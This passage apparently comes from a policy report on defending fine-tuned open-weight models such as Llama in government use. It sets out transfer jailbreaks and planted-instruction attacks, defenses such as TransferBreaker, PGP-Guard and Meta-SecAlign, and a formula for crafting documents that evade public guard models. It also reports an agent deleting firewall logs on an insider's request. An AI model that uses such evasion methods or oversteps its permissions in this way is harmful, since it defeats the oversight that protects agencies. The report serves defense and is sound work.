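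When the target used a different public model, the attack nearly stopped working. Changes made with one version of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, caused that version to rank a wrong caption first about 99 percent of the time. On three other models, the same method succeeded 2 to 7 percent of the time. The drop was much sharper than the one Tan and colleagues found between families of text models. However, Silva and colleagues did not design their method for transfer, and the text results show that designing for transfer can make a large difference.

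### Larger models and heavier fine-tuning

Most of the text models in these tests are small. The largest that Tan and colleagues tested were Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. The transfer success rate was 56 to 64 percent for the five fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and 52 to 58 percent for those of Llama 3. These rates are noticeably lower than the 68 to 81 percent for the five versions of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. The researchers had the resources to adapt the 70-billion-weight models only with LoRA, and they acknowledge that full fine-tuning might give different results.

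However, the rate did not fall steadily with size. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights had lower rates than Llama 3 with 8 billion, so extrapolating to the much larger models that the Pentagon may use next, such as Reflection's Beam, would be unwise. Even the two papers from 2026 tested public models from 2024 or earlier. Their age doesn't prevent a comparison with Defense Llama, which is also built on a 2024 model, but it makes it less clear whether the results apply to Beam or a customized Nemotron.

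The fine-tuning was also light. Tan and colleagues trained their main models in a single pass through 8,000 to 80,000 public examples, which took about 45 minutes for the smaller models. A contractor may use far more data and train in several stages. National models such as BgGPT, which continue the original training on large amounts of new text, probably differ more from their public base models than any model in these experiments did. The speech test with 1,000 hours of data suggests that more data may not give much protection, but that result may not hold for text models.

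The content of the fine-tuning could matter more than the amount. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless tasks that left the models' refusals intact, whereas Scale AI set out to reduce Llama's refusals. Either way, the success rate of transferred jailbreaks is a poor guide to how often planted instructions would work.

Success rates also depend on the test. GCG's success rate on the public Llama 3 8B was 34 percent in Tan and colleagues' experiments and 7 percent in Du and colleagues'. The two teams used different harmful requests and different models to judge the answers, and Du and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4o gave it a score of 5. Comparisons between methods within one paper are fairly reliable, but a figure such as 75.8 percent would probably change a good deal if another team used its own requests and judge.

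Even a low success rate can be enough for an intelligence service that can place many documents where an agency will collect them. If each input had a 12.4 percent chance of working and the results were independent, five inputs would have a 48 percent chance of producing at least one success. The real figure would be lower, because inputs made by the same method tend to succeed or fail together.

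## Can fine-tuning make the deployed model safer than the public one?

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model a task but leaves most of its weaknesses in place. A deployer can also fine-tune a model to resist attacks. Researchers have trained speech models on attacks prepared against the public version, scrambled a language model's weights before fine-tuning it, and taught models to ignore instructions in the documents they read. These methods considerably reduced successful attacks, but the protection shrinks as the attacker learns more about the deployed model.

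### Training on the attacker's own noise

The usual defense is adversarial training. At each step, the deployer finds the small change to an input that would most harm the current version of the model, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway. In *TransferBreaker*, this cut the twelve fine-tuned speech models' average word error rate under attack from 92.6 to 42.8 percent, which is still about two errors for every five words.

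The researchers got better results by defending against a narrower set of attacks, those made by an attacker who has only the public model. Such an attacker will make the noise that works best on that model. The deployer also has the public model, so they can calculate similar noise and train the deployed model on it.

Training on the public model's noise is easier than standard adversarial training. A recording is a long list of numbers, and noise can change that list in a huge number of directions. Standard adversarial training has to make the model less sensitive in whichever direction is currently worst, and that direction shifts as the weights change. Training on the public model's noise deals only with the directions in which the public model is weak, and these stay fixed because the public model doesn't change. For one version of Whisper fine-tuned on Polish, switching to the public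 model's noise cut the error rate under attack from 44.0 to 22.4 percent and the error rate on clean speech from 12.9 to 11.0 percent. Doubling the length of standard adversarial training only cut the error rate under attack to 41.5 percent.

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) had already applied the same idea to image classifiers. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, its model was right 62 percent of the time against the strongest transfer attack, compared with 36 percent for the best model with standard adversarial training. The PubDef model lost almost no accuracy on normal images.

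The full TransferBreaker method adds two more parts. During fine-tuning, it minimizes

L(f(x), y) + 4 L(f(x + δ), y) + 2.5 × (1/d) ‖h(x + δ) − h₀(x)‖²

where x is a recording, y its correct transcript, δ the noise, f the model in training and L a measure of its errors. The formula therefore counts errors on the clean recording once and errors on the noisy one four times. The last term concerns the model's internal representation, a list of d numbers. It compares h(x + δ), the representation of the noisy recording in the model being trained, with h₀(x), the representation of the clean recording in the public model. Keeping the two close stops the noise from pushing the model's internal processing off course.

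Half the time, the researchers calculate the noise δ from the public model alone. Otherwise, they start with the public model and gradually give more weight to the model in training, until both count equally. This produces noise that works on both models, which is the kind an attacker would find with a good surrogate.

With all three parts, the average error rate under attack fell to 27.8 percent, but on clean speech it rose from 16.4 to 18.9 percent, or about one extra error in every 40 words. That increase may not matter to an agency that transcribes phone calls. When the researchers applied mobile-phone compression to Polish recordings, all three of the defended models they tested made fewer errors than the ordinary fine-tuned ones.

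One training pass through 30 hours of audio took 5.2 hours on a single consumer graphics card, compared with 25 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning, but the finished model runs just as fast. Filtering out the noise before transcription was a poor substitute because the better of two filters left an error rate of 51.8 percent on attacked Polish recordings and more than doubled the errors on clean ones.

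### When the attacker knows the method

The 27.8 percent figure assumes that the attacker prepares his noise on the ordinary public model. He could instead read the paper, apply the same training to his own copy and prepare the noise on that. The researchers tested this by training surrogates on audiobook recordings. They also tested an attacker with the deployer's private training data and another with the deployed weights. The table shows the word error rates of four defended models.

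| What the attacker has | Whisper, Polish | Wav2Vec2, Polish | Whisper, Portuguese | Wav2Vec2, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model only | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| Public model and training method | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| The same, plus the private training data | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| Deployed weights | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

Knowing the method helps the attacker most, and the method is public. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a deployer should therefore expect an error rate closer to 45 percent than to 25. Against an informed attacker, TransferBreaker has little advantage over standard adversarial training. The average error rates across six Polish and Portuguese models were 43.1 percent with TransferBreaker and 45.0 percent with standard training.

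The private training data made a difference of only four or five percentage points, and keeping the weights secret added another eight or nine. Even an attacker who had the weights did less damage to the defended model than someone with only the public model could do to an undefended version, where error rates ran from 84 to 110 percent. These results cover speech and attacks meant to cause as many errors as possible. They don't show whether similar training would stop a planted sentence from distorting a written summary.

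### Scrambling the weights before fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues looked for a way to stop jailbreaks from carrying over between text models. They first tested six existing defenses against their own transfer attack. The table gives the average results for fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, including those for PGP-Guard, the defense they propose.

| Defense | How it works | Transfer success rate |
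|---|---|---|
| None | | 75.8% |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects inputs that don't read like natural text | 75.8% |
| In-context defense | Puts examples of refusals before each input | 74.0% |
| Self-reminder | Tells the model in its system prompt to behave safely | 73.6% |
| Safety examples | Adds 1,000 harmful requests and refusals to the fine-tuning data | 68.0% |
| Circuit breaker | Trains a LoRA addition to disrupt unsafe internal processing | 61.6% |
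| Intent training | Adds 1,000 examples labelled with the user's intent to the fine-tuning data | 60.6% |
| PGP-Guard | Secretly transforms the public weights before fine-tuning | 28.0% |

The perplexity filter stopped nothing because the attack produces fairly natural text. The attack was not designed to get around any of these defenses, so an attacker who expected them might do even better.

PGP-Guard relies on the fact that many different sets of weights produce exactly the same model. Each layer contains thousands of small computing units, and a deployer can put them in a different order without affecting the output, as long as he moves their connections with them. He can also rescale some of the weights in matching pairs. A language model decides which earlier words are relevant to the current one by multiplying two tables of numbers, Q and K. If A is a table that multiplies each column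 by some number, then

(QA)(KA⁻¹)ᵀ = QKᵀ

so whatever A does to Q, its inverse undoes in K. The deployer picks the orderings and multipliers at random, keeps them secret as a key, transforms the public model and only then fine-tunes it.

Before fine-tuning, the transformed model answers every input exactly as the public one does, so the same jailbreaks work on both. Any protection must therefore come from fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model inherits weaknesses through its starting model's internal representations, and that starting from a different internal arrangement interrupts this transfer.

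That explanation seems incomplete. Reordering the units should achieve nothing by itself, because common training methods apply the same rule to every weight and would produce the same fine-tuned model with its parts in a different order. Rescaling is more likely to matter. If the deployer multiplies one weight by ten and divides its partner by ten, a training step of a given size changes the first weight a tenth as much as before, relative to its size, and the second ten times as much. Fine-tuning would then change different parts of the model and might move it further from the public version. If so, the protection could depend on how heavily the deployer fine-tunes. The paper's defense experiments don't test reordering and rescaling separately, so we can't tell from them whether rescaling has this effect.

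Whatever the reason, the defense greatly reduced transfer success rates against the fine-tuned versions of all eight public models, to between 16 and 34 percent. It had little effect on ordinary performance. A version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on school mathematics solved 29.3 percent of its test problems with the defense and 28.3 percent without it. In one programming test, the share of answers that were valid Python fell from 83.1 to 80.0 percent.

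Tan and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the protected model's weights could defeat PGP-Guard by calculating a close approximation of the key, as earlier research on this kind of transformation has shown. They consider this infeasible in their setting because the attacker never sees those weights.

They also tested an attacker who guesses keys at random, applies them to the public model and fine-tunes surrogates from the results. The best of ten attempts succeeded 29.9 percent of the time on average across three model families, compared with about 25 percent for an attacker who ignored the defense. Each attempt took about 12 hours of processor time, which an intelligence service could easily supply. Such a service might do better by looking for inputs that work on many differently keyed surrogates at once, and the guessing test does not rule this out.

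### Teaching a model to ignore planted instructions

On a classified network, instructions hidden in documents are a more likely attack than jailbreaks. In *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley fine-tuned Llama and other open-weight models to resist such instructions.

Their method requires the surrounding software to label each part of the input, marking the user's request as one kind of message and the document as another. The researchers build training examples by planting a stray instruction in the document. In one, the user asks for a recipe for the dish named in the document, which contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. Training makes the model more likely to give the recipe and less likely to answer the question about yoga.

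An earlier version of this training always put the planted instruction at the end, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. When a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, it returned nothing. Chen and colleagues fixed this by putting about half of the planted instructions at the beginning. On AgentDojo, a test in which models carry out office tasks with software tools, the share of tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed rose from 15.5 to 84.5 percent.

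The trained model resists standard attacks very well. On one set of planted instructions, training cut the attack success rate from 95.7 to 0.5 percent. In a test closer to intelligence work, the researchers scattered two to ten planted instructions through news articles. These attacks succeeded 52.9 percent of the time against the original Llama and never against the trained one.

Attackers were much more successful when they had the defended model's weights. Using GCG, which searches for text to add to an input, they succeeded 47.1 percent of the time against the 70-billion-weight model, compared with 98.1 percent without the defense. Against the 8-billion-weight model, they succeeded 20.7 percent of the time, compared with 87.0 percent without it. Chen and colleagues say they have not solved prompt injection.

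The higher figures matter because Meta has published the defended weights. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues offer them on Hugging Face as *Meta-SecAlign-70B*, a LoRA adapter for Llama 3.3 that they describe as ready for commercial use. Applicants have to give their name, date of birth and employer, which is unlikely to stop an intelligence service. The page also lists a 0.5 percent success rate for an "adaptive" attack it doesn't describe, so a buyer who read only this page would get too favorable an impression of the defense.

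If an agency installed this model unchanged, its adversary could have the same weights and revise each attack after seeing how well it worked on them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) shows how much such revision can help. Attacks that could adapt succeeded up to 50 percent of the time against several defenses that had done well against fixed attacks, including Meta-SecAlign. However, the researchers measured this on only 40 cases, which they had selected as vulnerable. If the agency fine-tuned the model further in private, the adversary would again depend on his attacks carrying over to the agency's version.

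Training methods are still improving. *SecPO* (2026) reports that the GCG attack, with full access to the weights, succeeded 5.8 percent of the time against a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with its new objective, compared with 8.7 percent for the older one. The new objective did slightly worse against another attack, which succeeded 10.6 percent of the time instead of 9.7. These rates are well below the 20.7 percent for Meta-SecAlign's model of the same size, though the tests may not be directly comparable.

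### Should a vendor harden its public release?

Even if hardening works, research on image models suggests a drawback to having Meta or Nvidia do it once, before publishing a model, so that every user benefits. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) hardened 36 image classifiers with adversarial training. They then prepared attacks on eight models, four ordinary and four hardened, and tried them on sixteen larger ones.

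Hardened models classified 48.1 percent of the images correctly when the attacks came from ordinary models, but only 13.2 percent when the attacks came from other hardened models. The second figure is lower than the 32.9 percent that ordinary models scored against attacks from other ordinary models. Ordinary models also did worse against attacks from hardened models, scoring 26.6 percent.

Awad and colleagues think this is because hardened models rely on features that many models share. In a photograph of an ostrich, an ordinary model relied heavily on the feathers' texture, while a hardened one relied on the head, body and legs. An attack on the texture may fool only the model it was made for, but one that disrupts the bird's shape is likely to work on other models too.

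The test was harsh because the attackers could change each pixel by up to 16 levels out of 255, while the hardened models had trained on changes of only two. None of the targets was fine-tuned from the model that produced the attack, so the result is only suggestive for governments that adapt Llama.

If it does apply, a deployer is best off when only his own version is hardened and worst off when both his and the public one are. But a vendor can't keep the public version ordinary by withholding its hardened model, because an attacker can harden the public model himself, as the informed attacker in the speech experiments did. Hardening one Whisper model took about 21 hours of training on one graphics card. Chen and colleagues' results also favor publishing the hardened model, since attackers who held the hardened Llama succeeded about half as often as those who held the ordinary one. For planted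 instructions, at least, a hardened public release looks better than an unhardened one, as long as deployers don't rely on it alone.

### What has to stay secret

TransferBreaker works best if the attacker doesn't know that the deployer used it, but the deployer can't count on that. He can try to keep the fine-tuned weights secret. PGP-Guard needs both its key and the fine-tuned weights to stay secret, because the weights can reveal the key. The deployer uses the key only once and can then delete it, but he needs the weights for as long as he runs the model. Meta-SecAlign gives some protection without any secrets, and adding private fine-tuning might give more.

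Fine-tuned weights are easier to protect on an isolated server than on a soldier's laptop. The contractor that did the fine-tuning may also hold copies, and other agencies may too if they share models as the president's memorandum encourages.

Training a replacement model after a leak may not help much. The speech experiments included a surrogate that differed from the deployed model only in the random choices made during training, roughly as a stolen model would differ from a replacement trained on the same data. Noise prepared on that surrogate still produced error rates of 45 to 53 percent. A new PGP-Guard key might work better, since attackers gained little from surrogates with the wrong key.

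No government deployer is publicly known to use any of these defenses. Neither the papers nor Meta's Hugging Face page names one. Scale AI's public account of Defense Llama describes training on doctrine, law and writing style but doesn't mention training against attacks. An agency that used such a defense would have good reason to keep it secret, since the speech results show how much an attacker gains from knowing about it.

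Governments are involved in this research. The US Department of Homeland Security helped fund the Berkeley group that worked on Meta-SecAlign, and Du and colleagues developed their defense partly at a PLA university. That defense takes up only about 16 megabytes of extra memory, so it could fit on almost any machine that can already run the model, including one in the field.

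## Which protections around the model do deployers rely on?

When companies explain how they keep Llama or Nemotron secure for government work, they mostly describe where the model runs and who can access it. Lockheed Martin (2024) built Llama into LMText Navigator, which processes large amounts of data from many sources "securely and on premises", meaning on the company's own machines. More than 40,000 of Lockheed's American employees were already using the tool when Meta announced its exception for military work. Clegg likewise pointed to Amazon's and Microsoft's secure clouds and to IBM's work in agencies' own data centers.

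Palantir promises more protections for Nemotron. NVIDIA lists data controls, records for auditors and "architecturally enforced isolation", which keeps systems apart by design. *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026) adds that the isolation is specific to each customer and that customers have a right to have their data erased.

These measures deal mainly with theft and unauthorized access. None of the companies discusses an adversary who holds the public weights, or mentions testing its system against one. NVIDIA argues that openness makes models safer because independent researchers can find flaws that the developer missed, but a foreign laboratory can look for the same flaws and keep them secret.

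The companies wrote these announcements to attract customers, and they may have run tests they can't discuss. An agency that wants to know how its system would hold up against such an attacker still needs to see the results or run the test itself.

Official guidance is broader. The National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect classified networks, published advice in April 2024 on deploying AI systems built by others, according to CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). The fullest recent advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the NSA, CISA and the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It concerns agents, but much of it applies equally to a model that only reads and summarizes. It recommends several overlapping layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't expose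 the whole system. Some of these layers work just as well when the attacker has the weights, but others are much less effective.

### Isolation

An air gap stops a foreign attacker from using the deployed system to refine an attack, and it makes data very hard to steal through the model. Both protections hold even if the attacker has an exact copy of the deployed weights, which isolation also helps keep secret.

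An air gap does not keep out hostile content in the material the system is meant to read. An intercepted message containing a planted instruction enters by the same approved route as any other message, and an attacker who only wants to make the model's summary wrong doesn't need a connection out of the network. NVIDIA's assurance that air-gapped infrastructure "keeps the data and models secure" is therefore much more convincing as a claim about preventing theft than about preventing attacks that mislead the model.

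Deployers also have to carry the model onto the network. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ), the NSA and agencies in several other countries, describes two ways an attacker can put malware in a model file. The attacker can add malicious code to the package so that it runs when somebody loads the model, or hide pieces of malware among the weights, where antivirus software may not scan. In 2025, researchers were still finding malicious files that popular sharing sites had not flagged. The agencies recommend file formats that can hold weights but not executable code, and these formats rarely have significant drawbacks.

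Isolation also slows down the defender. A company that runs a chatbot online can install a new filter as soon as it has one, but on an air-gapped network someone has to approve the update and carry it across. An attack might therefore keep working on a classified system for some time after commercial services have blocked it.

### Control over where documents come from

A deployer can also restrict the sources of the text a model reads. In May 2025 the NSA's AI Security Center and its partners issued advice on protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems, as reported in HSToday's *NSA's AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices*. The later guidance from NCSC-NZ and its partners recommends getting data from reputable providers, holding it on a separate system and admitting it only after it passes an automated scan. That advice is for training data, but an agency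 could take the same steps with documents that a model will summarize.

This suits aircraft maintenance well, because a digital signature can confirm that nobody has changed a manual since the manufacturer published it. The signature does not protect against earlier changes, so if an intruder altered the text inside the manufacturer's network before it was signed, the altered manual would still carry a valid signature.

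Limiting an agent to trusted sources suits intelligence work badly, because agencies deliberately collect documents written by adversaries. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that an agent should account for how far each source is trusted. For example, the software could use an intercepted report in a summary but not let it trigger a search or a change to a record. It could also mark every statement that rests on a single hostile source, so the analyst knows which ones to check.

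An agency can also clean documents by turning each page into an image and reading the text back from it, which removes most text that a human reader would not have seen. This works regardless of how well the attacker knows the model. It doesn't stop attacks in the visible text, and it discards details of the file that an analyst may want, so the agency would have to keep the original somewhere the model can't read it.

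### Separating instructions from data

The agencies recommend giving an agent's input "a clear instruction hierarchy". The deployer's standing instructions would normally take priority over the user's request, and the user's request over retrieved documents. Whether the model respects that order depends on its training, and even the Llama model that Meta trained for this purpose resisted attacks much less well when attackers had its weights. The hierarchy is therefore among the protections that are stronger when the weights are secret.

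A deployer can get a firmer separation by dividing the work among agents. The agencies suggest distinct roles, such as "Reader", "Orchestrator" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. Suppose only the reader sees an intercepted report, and all it can pass on is a form with a date, place, unit type and number of vehicles. Ordinary software checks the form and rejects anything that doesn't fit. A planted sentence telling another agent to delete a file then can't reach that agent, even if the attacker knows every weight in both models.

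The attacker might still get the reader to enter 4 vehicles instead of 40, and his copy of the public model would help him find text that works. Many tasks also don't fit on a form. An analyst who asks what a foreign general seems to be worried about needs an answer in sentences, and those can carry the attacker's words further into the system.

### Narrow permissions

The agencies describe an agent that installs security patches on a company's computers and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting a record that investigators might have needed. If it had been able only to install approved patches, the second request would have failed however the insider had worded it.

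Under the principle of least privilege, each user or program gets only the access its task requires. Ordinary software outside the model enforces these limits, so studying Llama's weights does not help an attacker get around them. That makes narrow permissions one of the most dependable protections for an open-weight model.

Organizations often find these protections inconvenient, though. In another of the agencies' examples, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts to save time, and reviews the permissions only at installation. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions. The agencies recommend checking permissions at every request and issuing credentials for sensitive actions only when an agent needs them.

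They also advise organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The NSA (2026) joined in releasing that advice on 30 April. Five weeks later, the president's memorandum directed the military and intelligence agencies, including the NSA, to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". The memorandum does not strictly contradict the advice, since a model that only drafts text is not an agent. But mission planning is hardly low-risk, and each tool a contractor connects to a planning model makes it more like an agent and takes its use further from the NSA's advice.

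Even the strictest permissions don't protect against a bad summary, because a model with no tools can still leave an air defense site off a list.

### Guard models

A guard model is a second model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. For example, it might read each document before the main model does and hold back any that seem to contain planted instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend such filters, but write that strong controls on inputs can only "partially mitigate" many common risks.

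Filters built with machine learning can be fooled in the same ways as other models. NCSC-NZ and its partners note that attackers engineer inputs to get past spam filters and intrusion detectors, and often get around simple rules by changing their methods when a new control appears. An attacker usually has to learn what a filter blocks by sending it inputs and seeing which ones get through.

If the guard is public, he can do this at home. Meta publishes guard models for developers who use Llama, including Llama Guard, which checks text for unsafe content, and Prompt Guard, which looks for jailbreaks and planted instructions. None of the companies' announcements names the guard model it uses, if it uses one. An agency that took both its main model and its guard from Meta's public releases would let an adversary assemble much of the same system. He could then search for a document x that makes

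A(x) + λG(x)

as small as possible. A(x) is low when the public model produces the summary he wants, G(x) is the guard's estimate of how likely the document is to be hostile, and λ sets how much weight he gives to avoiding detection. Against a private guard he can calculate only A(x), and has to guess at the rest.

Criminals already rehearse this way against other security products. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes an attacker's private testing laboratory, which came to light in June 2026. Several AI agents searched security research for new techniques, tried malicious code against different security products and reported the results. These products were not guard models, but an intelligence service could organize the same kind of work against Llama Guard, with the added advantage of being able to see inside it.

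Fine-tuning a public guard on private examples might help, but attacks carried over well to fine-tuned chat and speech models. A little private training may therefore not hide the guard's weaknesses. Adversaries would probably find it harder to rehearse attacks on a guard that a contractor built from a different, unpublished model. The contractor would have to protect those weights as carefully as the agency protects its own.

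In May 2026, Apostol Vassilev, lead author of the catalogue of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. According to NIST, the proof builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which showed that a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove, and that adding more axioms leaves others. Vassilev reasons similarly that some prompt will always get past the existing guardrails, however many a developer adds.

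The proof shows that such prompts exist, but not how many there are or how to find them. A guard can still be worthwhile if finding a way past it takes more resources than an attacker has, which is the goal Vassilev sets for defenders. Publishing the guard makes that goal harder to reach, and a foreign government has the resources to search for much longer than most criminals. Vassilev adds that when hackers exploit a weakness in one company's system, others soon copy them elsewhere, so a public guard shared by several agencies could fail in all of them.

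Guards that screen outputs have a different weakness. They can detect a bomb recipe or a password in an answer, but they can't tell that a summary mentioning 40 air defense sites should have mentioned 41. A guard could catch the omission only by reading the sources too, which would expose it to the same hostile document.

### Logs

Logging can show what happened in an attack, but it doesn't stop one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and having the agent cite sources for the main points of its answer. Agents should not be able to change the logs. If an agency later discovers that a document was hostile, it can use the logs to find every summary that drew on it.

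Open weights make it easier to investigate a suspicious summary. The agency can keep the exact version of the model that wrote it, remove the hostile document from the inputs and run the model again. It should do this several times with and without the document, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If the agency uses a model through an outside service, the developer may have changed or withdrawn the version that wrote the summary.

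Knowing the weights does not let an attacker erase a log, but he benefits if nobody reads it. The agencies warn that AI agents produce very large logs, much of which is repetitive or of little use for oversight. Palantir promises full auditability, so the evidence should exist, but an agency still needs people or software to examine it.

Logs can also become training data. According to Edwards, Palantir's system records how people use a model and trains it further on those records. If a hostile document and the faulty summary it caused were among them, the next version of the model might learn the error. Palantir may well screen the records first, but NCSC-NZ and its partners caution that malicious changes are hard to detect in large datasets. Excluding everything from hostile sources would be safer, but an intelligence model would lose many of the examples most relevant to its work.

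### Human review

For agents, human review usually means that a person approves an action before the agent takes it. The agencies advise requiring approval for any action that could do serious harm or would be hard to reverse, and letting the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions those are. A person who has to approve the deletion of a record can ask why the agent proposed it. Agents can work faster than people can follow, so deployers have to limit approval to as many actions as reviewers can consider properly.

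Reviewing a summarizer's output is harder, because the reviewer can't spot an omission without going back to the documents. The reviewer could fully check a random sample of summaries, plus any that would affect an important decision. The agencies similarly recommend confirming the critical parts of an output against several sources.

An analyst's judgment doesn't depend on the weights being secret, but an adversary with the public model can still prepare for it. For example, the adversary can write 200 versions of a document, summarize each one with their own copy of the model, and send the version whose false summary sounds most ordinary. The deployed model may not produce the same summary, but the adversary has at least avoided the versions that would make an analyst suspicious.

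### A second model of different origin

A deployer can have two models do the same job and compare their answers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest redundant agents that check each other's outputs. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend training several models on different data, so that a compromised model's answers differ noticeably from the others'. If Llama lists 40 sites and a model from another developer lists 41, an analyst knows to check the difference.

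The comparison is useful only to the extent that the models fail on different documents. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama would be a poor choice, since both may inherit the same weakness from the public model. Models from different developers are a better choice, though some attacks work across model families.

An attacker who knows that an agency uses Llama and Nemotron can download both and search for a document that fools both. That is harder than fooling one, and much harder if the attacker doesn't know which second model the agency uses or can't download it. Keeping the second model secret therefore protects the check even when the main model is public. Running two models takes roughly twice the computing and regularly produces harmless disagreements, because two models seldom summarize a long report the same way.

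### An example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an adversary uses the public model to prepare 100 hostile documents and sends them to an agency's summarizer, and 25 of them would also work on the deployed version. The agency has a filter and a human reviewer who catches half of the bad summaries that reach him. If the filter is private, it catches 80 percent of the hostile documents, but if it is public, the adversary rehearses against it until it catches only 20 percent.

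| Hostile documents remaining | Private filter | Public filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the system | 100 | 100 |
| Would work on the deployed model | 25 | 25 |
| Also get past the filter | 5 | 20 |
| Also get past the reviewer | 2.5 | 10 |

The final figures are averages, so 2.5 means five successes in every two batches of this size. Publishing the filter quadruples the number of successful attacks, even though the model and the reviewer stay the same.

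The calculation for the private filter is

100 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5

and it assumes that the stages fail independently. That means a document that gets past the filter is no more or less likely than any other to get past the reviewer. The agency would normally have measured each rate separately, by trying the filter on one set of hostile documents and the reviewer on another. Multiplying those rates gives the right answer only if the reviewer does as well on the documents that the filter misses as he does on hostile documents in general.

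The reviewer may catch a much smaller share of the attacks that get past the filter than he catches when tested alone. For example, 20 of the 25 working documents might be crude and 5 subtle. The filter stops all the crude ones, which gives it its 80 percent success rate. In a separate test, the reviewer catches about half of the 25, but only crude ones. When the agency uses both, he sees only the 5 subtle documents and misses them all. Five attacks then succeed, the same number as with the filter alone, rather than the 2.5 expected if he caught half.

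The error can also go the other way, because a reviewer who knows the region might be especially good at spotting the fluent falsehoods that a filter lets through, leaving fewer than 2.5. The public-filter column may also be a little too pessimistic. It is based on 25 documents still working after the adversary has reworded them to avoid the filter, and some of that rewording would probably weaken the attack.

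An adversary who needs only one success has good odds in both columns. If each of the 100 documents had an independent 2.5 percent chance of getting all the way through, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 92 percent. At 10 percent each, it would be practically certain. The true chances would be lower because the documents' outcomes are not independent, but a filter and a reviewer do not make a large campaign harmless.

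The private filter's false alarms also matter. Suppose the 100 hostile documents arrive among 100,000 harmless ones, and the filter wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would hold back 1,000 harmless documents along with 80 hostile ones. Someone has to review all 1,080, of which only about 7 percent are hostile, and after a few days the agency may be tempted to make the filter less strict.

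### Testing the whole chain

The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires national security AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, including ones outside the system's intended operating conditions. Those circumstances would seem to include reading a document that an enemy has written to mislead the model. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action.

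Much therefore depends on how agencies test for robustness. As Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes with Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it." The standard testing methods that the memorandum calls for were due by early October, but White House officials review them before publication and agencies may classify them. The public may never learn whether the methods cover an attacker who starts from the public model.

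Other recent guidance addresses open models directly but concerns what the developer or a saboteur may have put into them. In July 2026 CISA advised federal agencies on how to evaluate AI systems that developers describe as open source. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) explains that an agency without access to a model's training data and training process may be unable to tell whether someone tampered with it. CISA recommends treating such a model as proprietary software of incomplete provenance and managing the risk more strictly. Llama, whose training data Meta has not published, falls into this category. But a model that nobody tampered with can still have weaknesses that an adversary finds in his own copy.

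Vassilev of NIST recommends that red teams, groups that attack a system on its owner's behalf, search constantly for prompts that defeat the guardrails. He also recommends updating the guardrails as the teams find new prompts, and planning how to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want deployers to test regularly whether an agent can get around its filters, monitors and human reviewers.

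An agency could adapt this to open weights fairly easily. It would give a red team the public model, any public guard and as many surrogates as the team wanted to train, but no access to the deployed system. The team would write its 100 documents, and the agency would mix them with ordinary ones and send them through the whole chain, with reviewers who did not know about the test. The agency would then count the errors that reached the final product to get its equivalent of the 2.5 or the 10, without assuming that the stages fail independently.

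The result would apply only to attacks no better than the red team's, so the agency would have to repeat the test as attacks improved.

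## Is a government safer with a model that adversaries do not hold?

The tests on hardened speech and text models showed that a model is harder to attack when the adversary lacks its weights, so a closed model is safer in that respect. But a government that relies on one gives up some control to the supplier, and keeping the weights secret does not fix faults the model has had since training.

Technology companies argued about this publicly in July 2026. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard. Some US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies responded with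 a letter defending open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic had not signed, but it said it had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good."

### The case for open weights

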